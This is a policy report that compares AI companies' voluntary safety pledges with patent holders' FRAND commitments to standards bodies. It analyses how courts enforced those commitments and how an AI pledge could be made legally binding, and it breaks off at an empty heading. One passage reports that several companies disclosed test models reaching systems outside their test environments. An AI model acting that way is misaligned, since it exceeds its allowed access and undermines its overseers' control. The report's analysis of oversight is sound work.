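# Making AI companies' voluntary safety pledges enforceable: lessons from patent commitments to standards bodies

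## What AI companies have promised and what patent holders promised before them

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2023 they have published voluntary safety pledges, some jointly at the prompting of governments and some on their own. They have promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, to let outsiders look for faults, and in some cases to hold back a model whose risks they cannot contain. An outsider who thinks a company has broken a pledge can complain in public but usually cannot make the company keep it.

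Patent holders were once in a similar position. They promised standards bodies that they would license certain patents on "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms, mostly without defining those terms. Courts later came to treat the promises as contracts that third parties can enforce. Their experience is therefore a useful precedent for anyone drafting an enforceable AI safety pledge or judging whether an existing one is enforceable.

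To keep the comparison concrete, this report uses an example called the sample pledge, which no company has made in exactly this form. In it, a company promises not to release any model above a stated capability threshold outside the company until an outside evaluator confirms that stated safeguards are in place. A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary, such as the ability to give real help to a novice who wants to make a biological weapon. An outside evaluator is an organisation, independent of the company, that tests its models or audits its safety practices.

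### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

President Biden announced the first joint pledges on 21 July 2023. He gave the companies the job of guiding innovation "with responsibility and safety by design to earn the trust of Americans" (White House, *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Eight more companies followed that September, bringing the total to 15 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions*, 2024).

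The text itself, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, is a list of eight undertakings. The companies agreed to:

- "red-team" their models, which means attacking them on purpose to find dangerous behaviour, using both staff and outside experts;
- work toward sharing information about risks with each other and with governments;
- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft;
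- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- develop ways for people to tell when sound or images come from AI;
- publish reports on what their models can and cannot do;
- prioritise research on societal risks such as bias;
- build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer detection.

The eight pledges differ a good deal in how easy it is to catch a company breaking them. A reader can check whether a report came out with a new model, but it is much harder to tell when a company has failed to "work toward" something or to "prioritize" it. Outside researchers have since tried to score how far the companies complied. None of the eight pledges requires a company to withhold a model because of its test results.

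Two clauses at the top of the document narrow it further. Where a commitment mentions particular models, it covers only those "overall more powerful than the current most advanced model" of the company concerned. "Current" could mean at the time of signing, in which case every stronger model since then is covered. It could also mean at the time of each new release, in which case a cheaper model slightly less powerful than the company's best would never be covered. In the second clause, the companies "intend" the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force. This states their plans but leaves open whether a company may change them.

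The second round came in May 2024 at a summit in Seoul, where the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Several were from outside the United States, including Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai of China. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), went further than the first round's because it committed each signatory to publishing a safety framework by the next summit, in France.

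A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, both before the Seoul summit. The summit added a common outline. A signatory has to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, justify them, explain how it will keep risks below them, and state what happens when a model reaches one. Signatories also "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep the risks below the thresholds.

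That sentence comes closer to the sample pledge than anything else in the joint pledges, but it has weaknesses. The company sets its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government "as appropriate". It also judges, under its own procedures, whether the remaining risk is low enough to go ahead. It should consider outside evaluation, and it must explain how outsiders take part, "if at all". The signatories may also let their approaches "evolve", provided they publish the changes and their reasons. So a company could raise a threshold the week before a model would cross it, explain the change in a blog post, and have a fair argument that it had kept its word.

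### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

Six companies signed the third joint pledge at the White House on 29 September 2026. It goes by two names, both taken from its full title, which the Beijing newspaper 新京报 (2026) gives in *加强对前沿人工智能模型的安全管控 美国多家科技企业签署协议* as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. "Super intelligence" here is President Trump's preferred word for AI in general, not a technical term, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*.

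The signatories were Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, lists Musk's company as xAI, while some later reports list SpaceX. xAI is now part of SpaceX, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) note in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump also signed. Microsoft and Amazon did not, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos were both at the lunch where the executives agreed the text. Zuckerberg had the idea and circulated the draft, and Huang helped gather support for it, according to The Next Web's *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (2026), which relies on reporting by Semafor and Politico.

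Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) has the fullest account of the four points:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it pursues the aims its developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and the company should make sure that its models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
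2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these and sees to it that the company deals with the problems.

Recent incidents prompted the words about hacking. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed that models under test had reached systems outside the test environment. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and said "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" (quoted by Rugaber and colleagues).

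Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding", but a moral duty gives nobody a right to sue. The White House announced no enforcement mechanism, as Duball reports, and 新京报 adds that the document contains no penalty for a breach. Trump did mention the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA, but as agencies that would go after bad actors, not hold signatories to their promises. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only "robust legal liability", regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm. Rugaber and colleagues point out that the companies were already doing some of what they pledged in the accord in some form, or had promised it before.

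In September the four points had no dates. The White House published dates on 3 December 2026, after the six companies met its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have in place minimum internal standards for those controls, and to "aim to hold" a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

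These commitments are more precise than earlier ones. On 1 January 2027, anyone could ask each of the six companies whether it has hired an auditor, and the answer would be yes or no. But the commitments are still voluntary, and they set no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could meet every December deadline even if its auditor has not yet examined a model.

The Seoul text and the 2026 accord each lack a part of the sample pledge that the other supplies. At Seoul the companies accepted a condition under which they must stop, but kept the power to decide whether it had been met. In 2026 they accepted an outside auditor, but none of the reported terms makes a release wait for the auditor's findings. The sample pledge roughly combines the two agreements. Since companies have signed each one separately, it is not far-fetched to think they might sign such a pledge, but it is less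 clear whether they would do so in a form that a court could enforce.

### A phone maker and a radio standard

The following example introduces the patent terms needed for the comparison. Its firms and figures are invented.

A firm called Northway works out how to keep a phone call going while the caller travels from one radio mast to the next. It obtains a patent, a state-granted right to stop others from using the invention for a limited number of years. Phones and masts from different manufacturers have to work together, so the industry needs a standard, a common technical specification. Companies agree on standards within standards bodies such as the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), which developed the GSM standard for mobile phones, and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which is responsible for Wi-Fi.

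The engineers at the standards body can choose Northway's method or one that is free to use but needs an extra part, which would add 10 cents to the cost of every phone. At this stage Northway's invention is worth at most 10 cents a phone, because a phone maker facing a higher price would buy the part instead. The engineers choose Northway's method and write it into the standard.

The National Academies' *A Comparison of SSO Policies and Practices*, a survey of 12 organisations involved in standard-setting, defines a standard-essential patent as a patent on an invention needed to follow a standard, so that nobody can follow the standard without infringing the patent. Standards bodies differ on whether a patent is essential when a way around it exists but costs too much to be worth using. IEEE counts such a patent as essential, and ETSI expressly does not.

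A few years later, network operators have put up thousands of masts, and a phone maker called Calder has designed its handsets around the standard. Calder is an implementer, a company that makes products following a standard and so needs licences to its essential patents. It earns $15 on each phone. Northway now asks for $12 a phone. The free method still exists, but a phone that uses it will not connect to any network, so Calder must pay or leave the market. It will pay up to $15 a phone. It might even accept a fee that leaves it with an overall loss, because it cannot recover the money it spent on design and only future sales count in the decision. If Calder refuses, Northway can ask a court for an injunction, an order to stop selling the phones.

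Economists call this hold-up, which means demanding excessive terms once others are locked in and cannot switch. The invention was worth 10 cents on the day of the vote and has not improved since. The other $11.90 comes from everyone else's decision to build on the standard. Users of a standard can become locked in because, according to the National Academies, deploying even a working alternative may no longer be economically feasible once the standard is in wide use.

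Standards bodies anticipated this problem and asked patent holders for a FRAND commitment, which is a promise made in advance to license essential patents on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. (Americans often drop the "fair" and write RAND, with the same meaning.) Northway keeps its patent and its right to payment, but gives up the freedom to refuse Calder a licence, to charge an unreasonable price, or to charge Calder far more than a rival in the same position. On one common reading, a reasonable price is close to what the invention was worth before the lock-in, or about 10 cents. Northway has good reason to agree, because if it refuses, the engineers may pick the other method and it will earn nothing from the standard.

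Some bodies ask for more. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for the Web, asks for licences free of charge. VITA, a body for military and industrial electronics, makes members declare their most restrictive terms before it adopts a standard, and sends disputes to binding arbitration. But these bodies are exceptions. Using information up to 2012, the National Academies found that standards bodies rarely try to define FRAND terms and that few state any goals for their patent policies. So the promises that courts ended up enforcing were worded about as vaguely as many of the commitments AI companies have signed.

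### How far the likeness goes

A FRAND commitment and an AI safety pledge are both voluntary, public promises on which other people rely. Those who make the promises also help write them. Zuckerberg drafted the accord that Meta then signed, and the National Academies think a standards body's patent policy can fairly be seen as the outcome of an open-ended negotiation among members with different interests. Those who make the promises also get something in return. Northway gets its method into every phone. The AI companies' return is less definite, but it includes public trust and perhaps lighter regulation by the legislature. Duball describes the 2026 accord as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes.

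Reliance is easier to prove in the patent case. Calder can show a court its factory and its invoices. The people who rely on an AI pledge are more scattered. They include a hospital that buys access to a model, a rival that pays for expensive testing because it believes the others are paying too, and a legislator who lets a bill drop. Most of them would struggle to show that the pledge led to their decision.

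AI companies' pledges also differ from patent commitments in who receives them. Patent holders make their commitments to ETSI and IEEE, which are permanent organisations with members and written patent policies. The White House published the 2023 pledges and two governments announced those of 2024, but it is far from clear that anyone accepted them in a legal sense. The Super Intelligence Force has taken a first step by agreeing dates with the companies.

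The two kinds of promise differ mainly in what the promisor gives up. A FRAND commitment limits what a patent holder can charge, while a safety pledge limits conduct that may harm people who never dealt with the company. When a patent holder overcharges, the company seeking a licence knows at once because the demand states a price. That company has lawyers and an obvious reason to use them, and if it wins, a lower price or a refund repairs most of the damage.

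Suppose an AI company breaks the sample pledge by releasing a model without the evaluator's confirmation. The people at risk might live in a town where someone later uses the model to attack the water supply. They have no dealings with the company and may never hear of the breach. They have lost nothing on the day of the release, and most such breaches will probably never hurt anyone, but a few could hurt a great many people, and no refund would repair that. The patent cases arose between businesses that could protect their own interests. A safety pledge has to work when the people it protects can't do that, so its drafter must deliberately provide several things that were mostly already present in patent litigation.

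### What an enforceable pledge has to settle

For someone who wants the sample pledge to bind, the work falls into nine tasks, best taken in this order:

1. Find out how a voluntary promise to a standards body became a contract that outsiders can enforce, and which features of the promise made the courts willing.
2. Put the AI pledge into a form someone can sue on. It needs a promisee, the party to whom the company makes the promise, and it should identify any intended beneficiaries, the people outside the contract whom the parties mean to benefit and who may therefore sue on it.
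3. Choose a body to receive and hold the pledges. Rival companies that agree together to delay products can run into competition law, so the body's rules need care.
4. Write terms precise enough to be breached: which models, what threshold, which safeguards, and what counts as a release.
5. Decide who determines what the pledge requires when the company and the evaluator disagree, and how quickly.
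6. Choose the law that governs the pledge and the court that hears the case, given that the company, the evaluator and the people at risk may be in different countries.
7. Prevent the company from withdrawing when the pledge becomes costly, which is likely to be the week a competitor releases something better.
8. Settle what a successful claimant can obtain. An injunction against a release is worth a lot on the day before it and much less on the day after.
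9. Work out what public authorities and public-interest groups can do where no private claimant has the means or the motive to sue.

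## How patent pledges became contracts that outsiders can enforce

Standards bodies at first negotiated over patents one at a time. By the 1930s they could see the risk of hold-up, but the organisation now called the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) stopped short of banning patented methods from standards altogether. Pocknell and Djavaherian describe its 1932 compromise in *The History of the ETSI IPR Policy*. ANSI would normally exclude patented methods, but would admit one if its owner granted "such rights as will avoid monopolistic tendencies".

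The FRAND wording that later became common came from antitrust law. In the mid-twentieth century, American courts hearing competition cases ordered patent holders to license their patents on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. ANSI later adapted this remedy into a promise that patent holders made voluntarily and in advance.

ETSI, founded in 1988, took up the idea under some pressure from competition authorities, which warned it that rivals who jointly choose one technology and shut out the others may be breaking the law. In October 1992 the European Commission published a paper calling for FRAND terms in standards. According to the English judgment in *Unwired Planet International Ltd v Huawei Technologies Co. Ltd & Anor* (Birss, 2017), this was the Commission's first public statement of such a requirement.

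### ETSI's strict policy and the softer one that replaced it

Under ETSI's first patent policy, adopted in March 1993, members agreed to license their essential patents by default and had 180 days to declare any they wanted to withhold. *Patent Injunctions and the FRAND Commitment* (Mossoff 2023) lists the other terms that caused the most anger. A member had to commit to a maximum royalty before ETSI adopted a standard. If it later gave one licensee clearly better terms, the others could demand them too. It also promised not to seek an injunction over an essential patent against any other signatory.

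According to the trade publication Tech Monitor, IBM complained that ETSI could not supply enough detail within the 180 days for a company to tell whether it owned a relevant patent. IBM also thought the policy reversed the usual responsibility, since the user of a technology normally has to make sure they do not infringe a patent.

Apple, AT&T, Motorola and Philips objected as well. Between 12 and 14 members wrote that they would leave ETSI if it went ahead with the policy. IBM, AT&T, Philips and others complained to the European Commission that the policy broke competition law, although ETSI had written it partly to comply with that law. President Clinton raised the matter with European officials, and a State Department official told ETSI's General Assembly that the policy was "a major departure from accepted international standard-setting practices". One American delegate later told Mossoff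 that people had called it "the anti-Motorola policy", because Motorola was the largest licensor in the business.

ETSI reopened the question in late 1993, and in 1994 it adopted the policy that is still in force with few changes. ETSI dropped the maximum royalty, the matching of better terms and the ban on injunctions. Sisvel's *The truth about the creation of the ETSI IPR policy* quotes one participant, Peters, who calls the 1994 policy "a complete reset". Sisvel's business is licensing patents, so it has an interest in that reading.

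Lawyers still disagree about what the retreat meant. Mossoff, who takes the patent owners' side, infers from the deleted ban that owners kept their right to an injunction. Pocknell and Djavaherian read the records of the same years and conclude that the drafters intended every implementer to be able to get a licence. The two views are partly compatible, because a patent holder can owe a licence to everyone who will pay for one and still be free to sue a company that won't.

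ETSI's strict text lasted about a year because the companies whose patents it needed could walk out. The vaguer text kept them in, and courts later enforced it. Thirty years on, scholars still use the deletions of 1993 and 1994 as evidence of what the surviving words mean, so if an AI company persuades the other signatories to delete a clause that would stop a release, its lawyers will probably cite the deletion later.

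### What a patent holder signs

Clause 6.1 of ETSI's policy contains the promise at the centre of its system. When an essential patent is brought to ETSI's attention, the Director-General must immediately ask the owner for a written undertaking, which the owner has three months to give. In it, the owner irrevocably declares that it is "prepared to grant irrevocable licences" on FRAND terms. The licences must at least allow others to make, sell, repair and use equipment that follows the standard. The owner may require anyone who wants a licence to offer the same in return.

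An owner can refuse to give the undertaking, but until it gives one, the committee writing the standard should be wary of using the technology and may suspend work. ETSI asks for the undertaking from everyone who declares an essential patent, including non-members, and French law governs the undertaking. ETSI does not check whether a declared patent is essential.

*Microsoft Corp. v. Motorola, Inc* (Robart, 2012), a decision of the federal court in Seattle, describes how IEEE uses a form called a letter of assurance. When IEEE learns that a standard may need a patented method, it asks the holder either to say that it knows of no such patent or to send the letter. In the letter, the holder promises either not to enforce the patent or to license it to "an unrestricted number of applicants" worldwide, free or at reasonable rates, without unfair discrimination. Once IEEE has accepted the letter,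 the holder cannot take it back, and it applies from the time the standard is approved until the standard is withdrawn.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency that sets standards, gives patent holders a form with three boxes: free licences, licences on reasonable terms, or neither. If the holder ticks "neither", the ITU leaves the patented technology out of the standard.

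The forms contain no price and no statement that an implementer could sue. IEEE disclaims any responsibility for deciding whether a licence is reasonable, and the ITU leaves negotiations to the companies concerned. The ITU's form also states that the declaration is not an actual grant of a licence.

### Microsoft v. Motorola

In October 2010 Motorola sent Microsoft two letters offering to license patents essential to Wi-Fi and to a video compression standard called H.264. Microsoft used both technologies in products such as the Xbox and Windows, and considered the royalties far too high. On 9 November it sued for breach of contract. Although Microsoft had no licensing contract with Motorola, it argued that Motorola had made separate contracts with IEEE and the ITU for the benefit of companies like Microsoft, and had breached both by sending the letters.

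Judge James Robart accepted the first two parts of this theory in February 2012. Robart (2012), the order in *Microsoft Corporation v. Motorola Inc, et al.*, covers them in barely a page because Motorola did not dispute them. Two weeks earlier, Motorola's lawyer had agreed in court that Microsoft could fairly claim to be a third-party beneficiary. Robart also cited earlier cases. In the oldest, *ESS Technology v. PC-Tel* (1999), a court in California let an outsider go ahead with a claim that a patent holder must keep its promise to a standards body. The theory was therefore more than a decade old, though it had not been tested much.

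Motorola changed its position at a hearing in May. Its lawyer now said that its letters to the standards bodies were open offers to the world, not contracts with those bodies. They were like a notice promising $500 to anyone who returns a lost cat. Such an offer becomes a contract only when someone meets its terms, which in this case meant applying for a licence and negotiating for it. Microsoft had gone to court instead, so if Motorola was right, Microsoft had no contract to enforce.

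Robart rejected this by going through the three things that make a contract under the law of Washington State:

1. *Offer.* The standards body makes it, by asking the patent holder to state its intentions so that the body can decide whether to use the technology.
2. *Acceptance.* The patent holder accepts by ticking the box on the form that says it will license on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.
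3. *Consideration*, meaning what each side gives in exchange for the other's promise. Motorola gave its promise to license. The standards body promised to include Motorola's technology in the standard, "or at least consider including" it.

The contract was therefore complete before Microsoft did anything. The remaining question was whether Microsoft could enforce it. Under Washington law, an outsider can enforce a contract made for its direct benefit, but not if the benefit is "merely incidental, indirect or consequential".

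Many American courts use a fuller version of this test from section 302 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, the American Law Institute's influential summary of contract law. Giving the outsider a right to performance must be appropriate to carry out what the contracting parties intended. In addition, either the performance must pay off a debt that the promisee owes the outsider, or the circumstances must show that the promisee intends the outsider to have the benefit. Anyone else who gains is an incidental beneficiary and cannot sue. If a city hires a builder to repave a street, the café on the corner may gain customers, but it has no claim when the builder is late. It might have one if the city had the builder promise to keep the café's entrance open.

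Microsoft's position resembled that of the café with the promised entrance. Motorola had promised licences to an unlimited number of applicants, and the ITU's stated aim was to make standardised technology "accessible to everybody". Robart concluded that the promises were "clearly designed to benefit potential licensees". He inferred this intention from the documents' purpose and did not require a clause that named Microsoft or gave implementers a right to sue.

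Robart also refused to read conditions into the promise. Motorola argued that an implementer had to apply for a licence and negotiate in good faith before it had any rights. But the forms contained no words such as "provided that" or "on condition", and when it is unclear whether words create a promise or a condition, Washington courts treat them as a promise. He added that if the duty began only with an application, Motorola could demand exorbitant fees from any company that had not yet applied.

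Robart ruled against Microsoft on one point, holding that an opening offer did not have to be on reasonable terms because Motorola's promise was about the licences it would eventually grant. Motorola only had to make its offers in good faith. A jury later decided that it had broken that duty, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the judgment in 2015 in an opinion by Judge Marsha Berzon.

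Lawyers often cite an earlier Ninth Circuit opinion in the case, from September 2012 (available from WIPO, the United Nations' intellectual property agency), for the rule that FRAND promises are contracts. The opinion supports the rule, but less firmly than its wording suggests. The appeal was about whether Robart could stop Motorola from enforcing a German court order, and the judges considered the contract only because his power to do so depended on it. They said "it is clear that there is a contract", and that Microsoft could enforce it. But Motorola had conceded both points on appeal, and the judges expressly left open whether Robart's February ruling was proper. Their account of the exchange is still useful. Motorola could have withheld its promise, and the ITU would then have designed around its patents, but Motorola chose to make the promise.

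In August 2012 Barbara Crabb, a federal judge in Wisconsin, reached a similar result. She held that Apple could enforce Motorola's promises to ETSI and IEEE as a third-party beneficiary. Microsoft (2012) sent her opinion to the Ninth Circuit a few weeks before that court ruled.

A court in Mannheim had reached the opposite conclusion that May. According to the Ninth Circuit opinion, it rejected Microsoft's contract argument because German law does not recognise contractual rights for third parties. That can't be the whole explanation, since section 328 of the German Civil Code expressly allows contracts for the benefit of third parties. Still, Microsoft could sue on the promise in Seattle but could not use it as a defence in Mannheim.

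### Unwired Planet v. Huawei

In the English case, the patent holder, Unwired Planet, sued Huawei for infringement in March 2014. It had bought the patents from Ericsson, and some of them were essential to mobile phone standards. Although Unwired Planet was not a member of ETSI, it had given ETSI its own FRAND undertakings shortly after acquiring the essential patents. The question was whether Huawei, which had no contract with Unwired Planet, could rely on those undertakings.

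By the time of the trial, neither side denied that the undertaking could be enforced in practice. The Court of Appeal had said so in 2016, but without exploring why. The trial judge, Birss, thought he should settle the legal basis anyway, because it might affect what the undertaking required. The uncertainty also mattered to a separate argument about competition law, which probably explains why Huawei's own expert told the court that Huawei could not enforce the undertaking under French law.

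French law, much like the law of other countries, starts from the rule that a contract affects only those who make it. The old Civil Code had this rule in article 1165 and an exception in article 1121, called *stipulation pour autrui*, or stipulation for another. Under this exception, one party obtains a promise from a second for the benefit of a third, who can then demand performance directly. Since a 2016 reform, the exception has been in articles 1205 to 1209.

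The two French law professors who gave evidence disagreed about whether there was a contract. Rémy Libchaber, for Huawei, pointed to ETSI's own guide, in which ETSI explains that its patent policy gives non-members some rights but no obligations. Bénédicte Fauvarque-Cosson, for Unwired Planet, did not dispute that the policy alone placed no obligations on non-members. She argued, and Libchaber did not accept, that a patent holder made a contract with ETSI by signing the declaration, whether or not it was a member.

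In his summary of the law, reproduced in EPLAW's *UK – Unwired Planet v. Huawei / FRAND* (2017), Birss held that the undertaking is under French law "a legally enforceable obligation which any implementer can rely on against the patentee". English courts can enforce it, and an implementer does not have to prove a breach of competition law as well. This matters because Birss also held that a royalty can be too high to be FRAND without being high enough to break competition law. An implementer who could rely only on competition law would have no remedy against such a royalty.

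Wolters Kluwer's *FRAND Is Not a Number* explains why the French doctrine suits standards so well. When a patent holder signs, nobody knows which companies will later make compatible phones. The doctrine allows this as long as the beneficiaries can be identified when the promise must be performed. It also explains why an implementer that has signed nothing has a right to demand that the patent holder keep its promise, even though it does not yet have a licence. Kluwer Patent Blog's *Unwired Planet judgment and the French Riviera* (2020) likewise treats the commitment as a form of stipulation for third parties, but adds that failing to reach a final agreement does not necessarily breach ETSI's rules.

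The American and English cases reached much the same place from different starting points:

| | Microsoft v. Motorola | Unwired Planet v. Huawei |
|---|---|---|
| Promisor | Motorola | Unwired Planet |
| Promisee | IEEE and the ITU | ETSI |
| Document | Letters of assurance and ITU declarations | Undertaking under clause 6.1 |
| Given in return | Inclusion in the standard, or at least consideration for it | French law does not require consideration |
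| Beneficiary | Microsoft, as a potential user of the standards | Huawei, as an implementer |
| Law | Washington State | France, applied by an English court |

An American or English drafter would have to identify what the signer received in exchange for its pledge, a problem that the entry on French law leaves out. It would have been harder to say what ETSI gave Unwired Planet for its signature, because Unwired Planet's patents came from Ericsson and the technology was already in the standards when Unwired Planet signed. The same difficulty would arise under American law if an AI company signed a pledge and got nothing identifiable in return.

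### Doubts about the contract, and ways around it

Libchaber objects that no contract with ETSI was formed, while other critics accept that there is a contract but think courts have read too much into it. In 2013, Motorola argued that judges may interpret and enforce contracts but not create them, according to the legal news site Groklaw (2013). Its agreements with IEEE and the ITU left the terms of each licence to negotiation. Motorola said that by working out the terms itself, the court was giving Microsoft a bargain that neither Motorola nor the standards bodies had intended.

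This objection has some merit. The forms do leave the terms to negotiation, and a court that supplies them is settling something the parties did not. But if a patent holder could escape its promise by failing to agree on terms, the promise would not protect anyone with less bargaining power. According to Wolters Kluwer, a court can decide such a case without inventing a duty. Some terms satisfy the promise and others do not, so the promise has content even if nobody can state it in advance.

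*A FRAND Contract’s Intended Third-Party Beneficiary* argues that a beneficiary can claim only what the contracting parties meant it to have. It finds no evidence in a typical FRAND contract that the parties meant to let an implementer pick single patents out of a portfolio and demand a licence to just those. The same reasoning could limit what outsiders can claim under a generally worded AI pledge. A court might accept that a company's customers are beneficiaries of a promise to test its models, and still find no sign that anyone meant to give them the test results.

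Contract law also offers little help when a promise is made to no one in particular. In *Patent Pledges* (2015), Contreras found more than 150 public promises that companies had made about their patents outside standards bodies. In the best-known example, Elon Musk announced in 2014 that Tesla would not start patent lawsuits against anyone who wanted to use its technology "in good faith". He made the promise to the whole world in a blog post, and Tesla received no payment for it. A safety framework that an AI company publishes on its own website is more like Musk's post than Motorola's letters to IEEE.

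An American claimant in that position can try promissory estoppel, a doctrine that makes some promises binding without an exchange. Under section 90 of the Restatement, the promisor must have had reason to expect that the promise would lead the promisee or a third person to act or hold back from acting. The promise must have had that effect, and enforcing it must be the only way to avoid injustice. Microsoft pleaded promissory estoppel alongside its contract claim, but Robart's rulings on Motorola's commitments rested on contract.

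The weak point of promissory estoppel is that the plaintiff must prove it relied on the promise. Even a manufacturer that has built a factory may have adopted the technology because everyone else had, without hearing of the pledge. In *A Market Reliance Theory for FRAND Commitments and Other Patent Pledges*, also from 2015, Contreras proposes that courts presume reliance unless the promisor disproves it. He borrows the idea from American securities law, under which investors who claim that a company lied do not each have to prove that they read the false statement, because the law presumes that the market price reflected it.

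*Patent Pledges* argues that courts should enforce a pledge only if it is likely to lead others to act. It also proposes a public register of enforceable pledges, with government incentives to use it, because pledges are easy to lose track of and to withdraw.

It is unclear how an AI safety pledge would fare under this approach. Companies that make patent pledges usually want other firms to rely on them and adopt the technology. Companies more often make safety pledges to reassure the public or a government, and people who feel reassured may not do anything differently. A rival that paid for testing because of the pledge would have a better argument. But market reliance is a professor's proposal, while court judgments already support the contract route, so a drafter who can choose would be unwise to depend on market reliance.

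### Four features that carried the weight

The promises that courts enforced were made to standards bodies. The body had to ask for the promise and have some stated purpose in asking. Judge Robart relied on the ITU's written policy to decide whom Motorola's promise was meant to help. The body did not have to be willing to enforce the promise itself, since IEEE and the ITU had disclaimed any role in licensing disputes and took no part in Microsoft's lawsuit.

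The patent holders had also signed a form. The Seattle court treated ticking the box as acceptance. The form mattered even more in the London case because Unwired Planet was not a member of ETSI, and both experts agreed that the policy alone did not bind non-members. Another advantage of a standard form is that every patent holder makes the same promise in the same words. A company that drafts its own pledge can include phrases like "as appropriate" or "intends to", and a court then has to decide whether the company promised anything.

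The patent holder got something in return for its commitment, though in Robart's view a mere promise to consider the technology was enough. The ITU could also penalize refusal by leaving the patent out of the standard. General goodwill after a public announcement would be much harder to present as one side of a bargain.

Finally, a court could identify the beneficiaries. Nobody could have listed them when Motorola signed, but the class includes any company that makes a product following the standard, and a judge can check that by looking at the product. Most AI safety pledges are meant to protect the public, a much less manageable class, and a court might well decide that a promise for everyone's benefit gives no particular person the right to sue.

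## Putting an AI safety pledge into a form someone can sue on

No AI pledge so far clearly has all four of the features that made Motorola's letters enforceable. A drafter can still start from wording that companies have accepted. To find what that wording lacks, the drafter can check whether the company made a promise or only described its plans, who received the promise, what the company got in return, and whom the promise was meant to benefit.

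### Two existing pledges read as contracts

Among the joint pledges, the Seoul commitments of 2024 are the best candidate for enforcement because they include a promise to hold back a model. Much of the wording is promissory. In the copy kept by AGORA, an online collection of AI policy documents, the signatories "undertake" to develop their models responsibly, and under paragraph VI they "will" adhere to the previous five paragraphs. Paragraph IV combines statements of intent with a promise. The signatories describe processes "they intend to follow" when a model reaches a threshold, then "commit" not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they cannot contain.

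A court could treat that last sentence as a promise. The company would reply that the opening lines call the commitments "voluntary". This defence is weaker than it sounds, since patent holders also made their promises to ETSI voluntarily. "Voluntary" may mean only that nobody had to sign. But it may also mean that a signatory is free to stop, and a judge might well prefer that reading because the signatories also reserved the right to let their approaches evolve.

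The other questions are harder for a claimant. The British and South Korean governments announced that the companies "have agreed" to the commitments, but didn't specify with whom. Neither government promised anything in return. A claimant's best argument is probably that the companies agreed with one another, because each company's promise can then count as given in exchange for the others'. The signatories also didn't identify anyone they meant to benefit. Among outsiders, the home governments come closest, because a company "should" share with them details too sensitive to publish.

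The earlier American text, the White House document, has a similar gap. It gives three reasons for red-teaming: it helps the companies make successful products, keeps the public's trust, and protects national security. A court trying to identify the intended beneficiary might first settle on the companies.

President Trump's signature on the Joint Commitment of September 2026 makes it look more like an agreement between two sides. But the four points quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* place duties only on the companies. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that Trump published the document the same day on his own social network. Trump's description of it as "morally binding" could also hurt a claimant. In American law, people can make a contract without thinking about legal consequences, but if they show that they want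 none, a court may find no contract.

A company's own safety framework is usually weaker still. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, since revised, Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The commitment is fairly clear, but Anthropic made it to the world at large and received nothing specific in return. Its board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the directors. Anthropic also reserved the option to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

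Calling a commitment a "policy" can make it unenforceable. In *Kleinwort Benson v Malaysia Mining Corporation*, decided by the English Court of Appeal in 1989, a bank had lent money to a metals trader whose parent company refused to guarantee the loan. The parent instead wrote that its policy was to ensure that the trader could always meet its liabilities. After the tin market collapsed, the parent refused to pay. The court held that the parent had truthfully described its policy at the time and had not promised to keep it. An AI company whose framework begins "our policy is to test every model" could make the same argument.

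AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks what AI companies have committed to, recommends that companies explain their plans but distinguish them from binding commitments. The distinction would also help drafters, because a company can keep its full framework flexible and put the one or two promises it is willing to be sued on in a separate contract.

### Who could receive the promise

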